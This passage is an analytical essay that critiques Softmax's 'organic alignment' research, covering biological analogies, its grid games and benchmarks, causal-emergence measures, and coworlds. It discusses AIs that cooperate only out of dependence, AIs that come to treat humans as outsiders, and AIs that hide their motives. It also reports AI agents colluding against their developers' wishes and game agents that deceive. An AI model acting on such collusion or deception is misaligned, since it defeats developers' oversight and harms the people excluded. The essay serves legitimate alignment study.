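Part of it is a set of controls inside each cell. A gene called TP53 helps stop damaged cells from dividing or makes them kill themselves, and people who inherit a faulty copy usually develop cancer, often when young. Shear counts this cell suicide as care. But a built-in program that shuts down a faulty part for the good of the whole also looks a lot like the off switch that advocates of control want to put in AI.

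Cells also have a reason to cooperate that humans and AIs lack. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilized egg and carry almost the same genes. A liver cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but its genes reach the next generation through eggs or sperm. A cancer cell's descendants nearly always die with the patient, so evolution has favored cells that serve the body.

People and AIs have no such shared descent. Copies of one AI model resemble near-clones of each other, so if the logic of the body applied to them at all, it would suggest that AIs might cooperate closely with other AIs and exclude people. Under Shear's plan for succession, if AIs could influence which of them got successors, those that were best at being copied would spread, whether or not they were good for anyone else. To prevent that, somebody would have to choose the successors, which is a form of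 control.

Insect societies are a better test, because their members are relatives but not clones. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs, a behavior called policing. In *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where policing destroyed them more effectively. Workers also held back more in species where they were less closely related, so closer kinship didn't explain their restraint.

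Ten species make a small sample, and a correlation can't prove that policing caused the restraint. Still, the result fits badly with Shear's division of labor. Policing in these insects seems to deter most workers from cheating by making it pointless, as well as catching the occasional cheater. In the game above, this deterrence corresponds to lowering the payoff from acting alone.

Another objection is that the prevalence of organic alignment in nature proves little, even if Shear describes it correctly. Softmax says evolution has used organic alignment more often than any other form for living things. But evolution works through small changes that have to be useful at once, while engineers can plan a system before building it, so the absence of designed control in nature doesn't show that it would fail. Nature also has plenty of hierarchy. Brains direct muscles, and nearly all the human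 teams and nations that Softmax lists as examples of organic alignment have leaders.

### Whether strong AIs would go on needing people

The hardest problem for the mechanism is that it begins with dependence, which can end. An AI might cooperate only because it needs people to run power plants and build chips. Until robots could do those jobs, it would look just like an AI that cared about people.

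Shear replies that intelligence helps an agent stay aligned inside a shared basin. A smarter friend does understand your needs better. But scalable oversight rests on a similar hope, and intelligence also makes it easier for an agent to manage without others. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the AI already cares about others.

In the discussion of *Alignment first, intelligence later*, one participant set out Softmax's view that an AI can be safe only if it sees itself as part of human civilization, endorses this on reflection and wants that civilization to flourish. Another participant agreed that reflective endorsement matters, at least eventually, but thought an AI could equally endorse following a specification and accepting correction. Even if safety does require the attitudes Softmax describes, it doesn't follow that interdependence will produce them.

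A commenter in *Alignment first, intelligence later* further objected that organically aligned AIs might come to see humans as parasites on the larger whole instead of useful parts of it, and that the same human process that builds families and nations also produced Stalin and Mao. The commenter could find no Softmax material that dealt with either objection. Shear's cancer comparison covers a dictator who grows at everyone's expense, but it doesn't answer the parasite objection as easily. An immune system attacks whatever it fails to recognize as part of the body, so if the AIs decided who belonged to the society, its defenses could attack people.

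Competition could have the same effect without any AI turning against people. If some AIs spend a tenth of their resources on looking after humans and others spend nothing, the second group can invest more and will tend to grow faster, unless the rest of society is strong enough to stop or tax them. A rule that every AI must support some humans would help, but AIs under pressure would try to comply with as few resources as possible.

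Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy, descend from bacteria that survived a very unequal merger. These bacteria once lived on their own. Their descendants have flourished inside other cells for more than a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes, many of them to the cell's nucleus, and can no longer live anywhere else. People could similarly be well looked after as part of a flourishing whole but have no say in where it was going.

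## What Softmax has built and what the evidence shows

Softmax's research depends on the hypothesis, stated on its team page, that the agents that stay aligned with people are "the kinds that stay aligned with each other". If this is true, researchers can study alignment in groups of simple agents, where experiments are cheap and failures do no harm, and expect the lessons to apply to alignment between AI and people.

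An AI that gets on with people would plausibly get on with other AIs too. Softmax's approach also depends on the reverse, that AIs that learn to cooperate with each other will cooperate with people. That is harder to believe, because members of a group can be loyal to one another and still harm outsiders. A good test would train one set of agents to cooperate, leave a similar set without that training, and compare how both treat people who took no part in the training and have little to offer them.

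### From small groups to groups with people

Softmax set out a staged plan at its launch. Each successful group of agents would become a single larger agent in the next stage, until the groups could include humans. At each stage, the company would check its theory against what the agents did.

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Ten agents that share a food store have a reason to cooperate, but two such groups may have a reason to fight over food, and human groups are often most united when they have an enemy. The last stage also differs fundamentally from the others, because Softmax can set its agents' rewards but not people's.

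### What the agents see, do and earn

Softmax's early games run on MettaGrid, its open-source engine for grid-based worlds. Metta AI, the company's public code project, describes a version in which each agent sees only the squares near it. The agent collects diamonds, turns them into energy at a charging station, and uses the energy at a "heart altar" to earn its reward. Every action also uses energy. An agent can attack another, which freezes the victim for a while and lets the attacker steal from it. A shield stops attacks but drains energy. Agents can also share what they have and leave markers for each other.

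The unusual feature is a kinship system in which the developers decide how closely related any two agents are, and relatives share in each other's rewards. For example, if an agent earns 10, its relative earns 4, and each also receives half of what the other earns, the first agent's total reward in training is 12. Metta AI compares this to family bonds and suggests that something "akin to love" may be crucial to cooperative AI.

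The developers of such a game build care into the reward, so the game can't show that dependence produces care, though it can show how agents behave once they have a stake in each other's success.

The company's later Alignment League Benchmark scores agents as teammates. The first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, puts a team of agents called Cogs on an asteroid, where they gather carbon, oxygen, germanium and silicon and assemble them into "hearts". According to Softmax's *CoGames*, the agents earn a reward only when they complete a heart. A hostile swarm, the Clips, takes over their facilities. The Cogs see only part of the map and can communicate only by moving and showing symbols such as a heart.

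Softmax's *the alignment league benchmark* describes a benchmark that draws teams at random from a pool of agents, often built by different people. The main measure estimates how much better a team does with a given agent than with a replacement. If teams average 12 hearts with the agent and 9 with the replacement, the agent is worth 3 hearts.

Random teams make this a fairly demanding test because an agent can't rely on habits it developed with one familiar partner. But the whole team shares one score, so its members already have the same goal. According to TBPN Digest, Shear distinguishes between whether a system can align and whether it actually does. The benchmark measures the ability, so an agent could rank first and still betray its team in a game that rewarded betrayal. Softmax plans to add human players and games in which agents have to develop shared goals and values.

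### Measuring when a group acts as one

The plan also needs a way to tell when a group has become a larger agent. Shear's candidate is causal emergence, a measure of how much each scale of a system explains its behavior. He told McKenzie that you can explain a person's behavior partly as that of a buyer and seller, partly as that of a family member and partly as that of an animal that likes sugar. In principle, the measure would show how much each level explains and whether the person was becoming more or less part of a larger whole.

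Softmax paid for the current version of the theory. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, describes a system as a set of states with probabilities of moving from one to another, and scores it on two properties. Determinism is high when each state leads reliably to one next state. Specificity is high when different states lead to different results. The score is

determinism + specificity − 1

and runs from 0 to 1. The next step is to merge some states and calculate the score again. If it rises, the coarser description captures causes that the finer one blurs.

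One of Hoel's examples has eight states. Four of them always lead to a next state, a different one for each. Each of the other four leads at random to one of those same four. A random choice among four states has 2 bits of uncertainty, and the maximum for eight states is 3 bits, so each of the random states has a determinism of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The average over all eight is 2/3. Specificity is 1, because all outcomes are equally common, so the score is 2/3.

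Merging the four random states into one raises the score to 1, because the merged state always leads back to itself and no randomness remains. The gain of 1/3 is the causal emergence. If treating five agents as one team produced a similar gain, that would be some evidence that the team was a real unit.

Nobody can yet run this calculation on anything like a Softmax game. There are 877 ways to group seven states and more than 50 trillion ways to group twenty. Shear conceded in 2025 that the method wasn't efficient enough. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) describes a shortcut that handles networks of 40 states and presents its results as a proof of principle. A small grid with a few agents on it has far more than 40 states.

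Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, objected to an earlier version of the theory, partly because changing a merged state leaves open which of the underlying states to change. Jansma and Hoel answer that the mathematical criticisms of the old version don't apply to the new one, which Hoel published in the journal *Patterns* as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026).

Even a version of the score that could be computed quickly would leave out how a system treats those outside it, which matters most for safety. The score measures how tightly a system's parts work together, so a well-drilled army occupying a country could score as high as a happy family.

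### Learning without forgetting or freezing

An agent that belongs to a changing group has to keep learning, and Shear describes two ways this goes wrong. The first is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores all its skills in the same numbers, called weights. Training on a new task changes weights that an old task relied on, and the reward for the new task doesn't penalize losing the old skill. An AI that had learned one family's habits could lose them while learning another's.

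The second is mode collapse, in which the system settles on one kind of answer regardless of the situation. Shear also uses the term for becoming too rigid to learn anything else, which many researchers call loss of plasticity.

Reducing one of these failures worsens the other, because locking the important weights protects old skills but makes the system more rigid. Shear compares the system to a balloon held up partly by struts and partly by air pressure. It bursts if too much air enters too fast, but if all the material goes into struts facing one way, it can't take pressure from another. He says developers have mostly got around this by building very large models, which have room for both old skills and flexibility, and then freezing them.

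Softmax hasn't announced a solution, and a solution would make safety testing harder. Testers can examine a frozen model before release and know the same model will be in use a month later, but a model that keeps learning may have changed since they tested it.

### The red and blue buttons

Softmax's most concrete proposal for training starts from a poll that spread on Twitter. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, uses it to examine how AI models reason about other people. With 100 voters, the results look like this:

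| Blue votes | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 49 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 51 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 |

For a voter who only wants to survive, red weakly dominates blue, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. If 50 or more of the other 99 voters press blue, the voter lives either way. If 49 or fewer do, the voter lives only by pressing red.

This reasoning can fail for someone who values other people's lives above their own. If exactly 50 of the others press blue, one more blue vote saves all 50. Agarwal says the reasoning stays valid even for such a person, but acknowledges this exception in a footnote and expects red to win under most assumptions about how others vote.

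Suppose the voter has no idea how the others will vote and treats every number of blue votes from 0 to 99 as equally likely. Pressing blue has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 50 people and a 1 in 2 chance of killing the voter. On average, it saves half a life and loses half a life. Someone who values every life equally therefore has no reason to prefer either button, but should press blue if they expect a close vote.

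Agarwal reports that models often lean toward blue when they answer quickly and more often choose red when they reason at length, usually citing the dominance argument. This may be because models pick up cooperative habits from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, then learn from training on mathematics and code to ignore the story and solve for the best individual move. Agarwal warns that the results are inconclusive, because models can play different characters and small changes in wording change their answers, but the results are a reason to run a proper experiment.

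The essay's better point is that the right button depends on who else is voting. If the poll were repeated, people could safely press whichever button usually won. An even split kills the most people. But a population that relies on blue can make up to 49 mistakes without any deaths, while in one that relies on red, even one mistake is fatal.

Agarwal therefore proposes reinforcement learning from social evolution. Agents would train in worlds where they have to bargain, form coalitions, build reputations and repair trust, and would earn rewards for finding forms of cooperation that hold up even when agents could gain by cheating. The proposal is modeled on coding, where AI learned something by reading code but improved dramatically once training let it run programs and see whether they worked.

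The analogy has a gap, because a program either passes its tests or fails, and there is no such test for good cooperation. Members of a price-fixing cartel can reason well about each other and keep the cartel going for years. Agarwal admits that multi-agent life has also produced mass slavery, factory farming and the risk of nuclear war, and that AIs in an arms race might get better at hiding their motives. Agarwal answers that a world of many agents may be coming anyway. But slaveholders cooperated well with each other, so a reward for stable cooperation would have to count the people outside the group, and somebody would have to decide who those people are.

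### The turn to coworlds

By late 2026 Softmax had reorganized its public work around coworlds, its name for multiplayer game environments where people and their AI agents compete and cooperate. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* invites a person to work with a coding agent, such as Claude or Codex, to build a program that plays in a league. After each match, the pair studies the replay and the logs, changes the program and enters it again. Softmax argues that today's AIs train on "static, single-player problem sets", while the real world is social and keeps changing.

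Its main example is *Crewrift*, an eight-player game of hidden roles. Six crewmates carry out tasks and vote on whom to eject, while two imposters kill crewmates and try not to get caught. By default, players get 1 point for a task, 10 for a kill and 100 for a win. A crewmate who finishes all eight tasks and wins gets 108 points, and an imposter who kills two crewmates and wins gets 120. Softmax notes that this scoring favors imposter play and winning. When Softmax's sample player is an imposter, it pretends to work at task stations and may report a body to deflect suspicion.

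Lying in a game of hidden roles doesn't make a person dishonest, and agents that can spot a liar would be useful in a society of AIs. Still, a league rewards agents for winning, and for cooperating only when that helps them win. Some coworlds aren't social at all. In Softmax's *Sokoban*, a single agent pushes crates around a walled room, and the league ranks it mainly by how many levels it solves.

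Softmax originally planned for people to join at the end, once groups of agents had learned to align. In Coworlds, people take part from the start, but mostly as coaches, and the program they send into the game may not learn anything while it plays. Because many different people design the players, Softmax's agents get a wider range of partners and opponents than the company could easily invent. Softmax presents the leagues as part of the same mission, and its description of them repeats the central hypothesis by saying that the skills agents earn there, including cooperation and negotiation, "carry into the real world".

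### What the evidence shows so far

Softmax has published code, game rules, a benchmark, league standings, replays and essays, and it has funded Hoel's theory. It has not published direct evidence for the hypothesis, such as an experiment showing that its agents form a whole by Hoel's measure, that a group of them can learn as one larger agent, or that agents trained to cooperate with each other treat people better than other agents do.

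Experiments outside Softmax cover parts of the question. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) uses the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each play safe and catch a hare alone. It compares ordinary learners with learners that also take into account how their partner is learning, starting both from a grid of different initial tendencies to cooperate. There were 72 starting points where only the partner-aware learners reached cooperation in at least half of their runs, and none where only the ordinary learners did.

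This fits Shear's idea of an attractor basin that grows when agents model each other. But the players learned together and never played with strangers, and mutual cooperation was already the best outcome for both.

Results with unfamiliar partners and people are more mixed. In *ColorGrid* (2025), a "leader" agent that stands in for a human knows which color of block earns points, and a "follower" has to work out the color and help. A standard multi-agent learning method failed when the goal kept changing and only the leader knew it. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha and colleagues had more success by training agents with a single partner across a huge variety of computer-generated cooperative tasks. These agents worked better with real people than agents trained with competing methods.

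That is probably the best outside evidence for Softmax's approach, and it supports the idea of training in many different games. But it involves people and agents with a common goal, so it is little evidence of whether an agent would stay on a person's side once their interests diverged.

Agents can also cooperate at people's expense. The forum post *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* cites Carichon and colleagues' argument that individually well-aligned agents can drift away from pro-social values as a group when they compete or cooperate. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI cooperated against their developers' wishes, as the evaluation organization METR reported in August.

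The OpenAI case disproves the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which any agents that work well together will also work well with people. It doesn't refute Softmax's method, because nobody had trained those agents with it. Shear could reasonably say that they had learned to follow orders but not to see people as part of their group. But nobody has shown that agents trained Softmax's way would have behaved better, and they would presumably be even better at coordinating.

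### Whether the work mainly makes AI more capable

That possibility is behind another objection. The post *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* says the direction could be valuable but might be "mostly useful for capabilities". An agent that can predict what others want, negotiate with them and win their trust is better at both teamwork and manipulation. Metta AI's stated goal is to develop generally intelligent agents, and the coworld site invites people to "level up" their coding agents.

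Softmax's closest reply is in its mission statement, where it accepts that its plan will make AI more capable but describes the plan as "capabilities growth that leads with organic alignment the whole way". This would be a good answer if each gain in capability came with a matching gain in care that nobody could remove, but the company's published tests measure only capability. Its code is also public, so another developer could use the training methods without the kinship rewards.

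The harm so far is probably small, because Softmax is small and far larger laboratories are already training agents to work in teams. The objection will matter more if the research succeeds, because a method that made AIs much better at cooperating would be valuable to every developer, including those with no interest in making AIs care about people.
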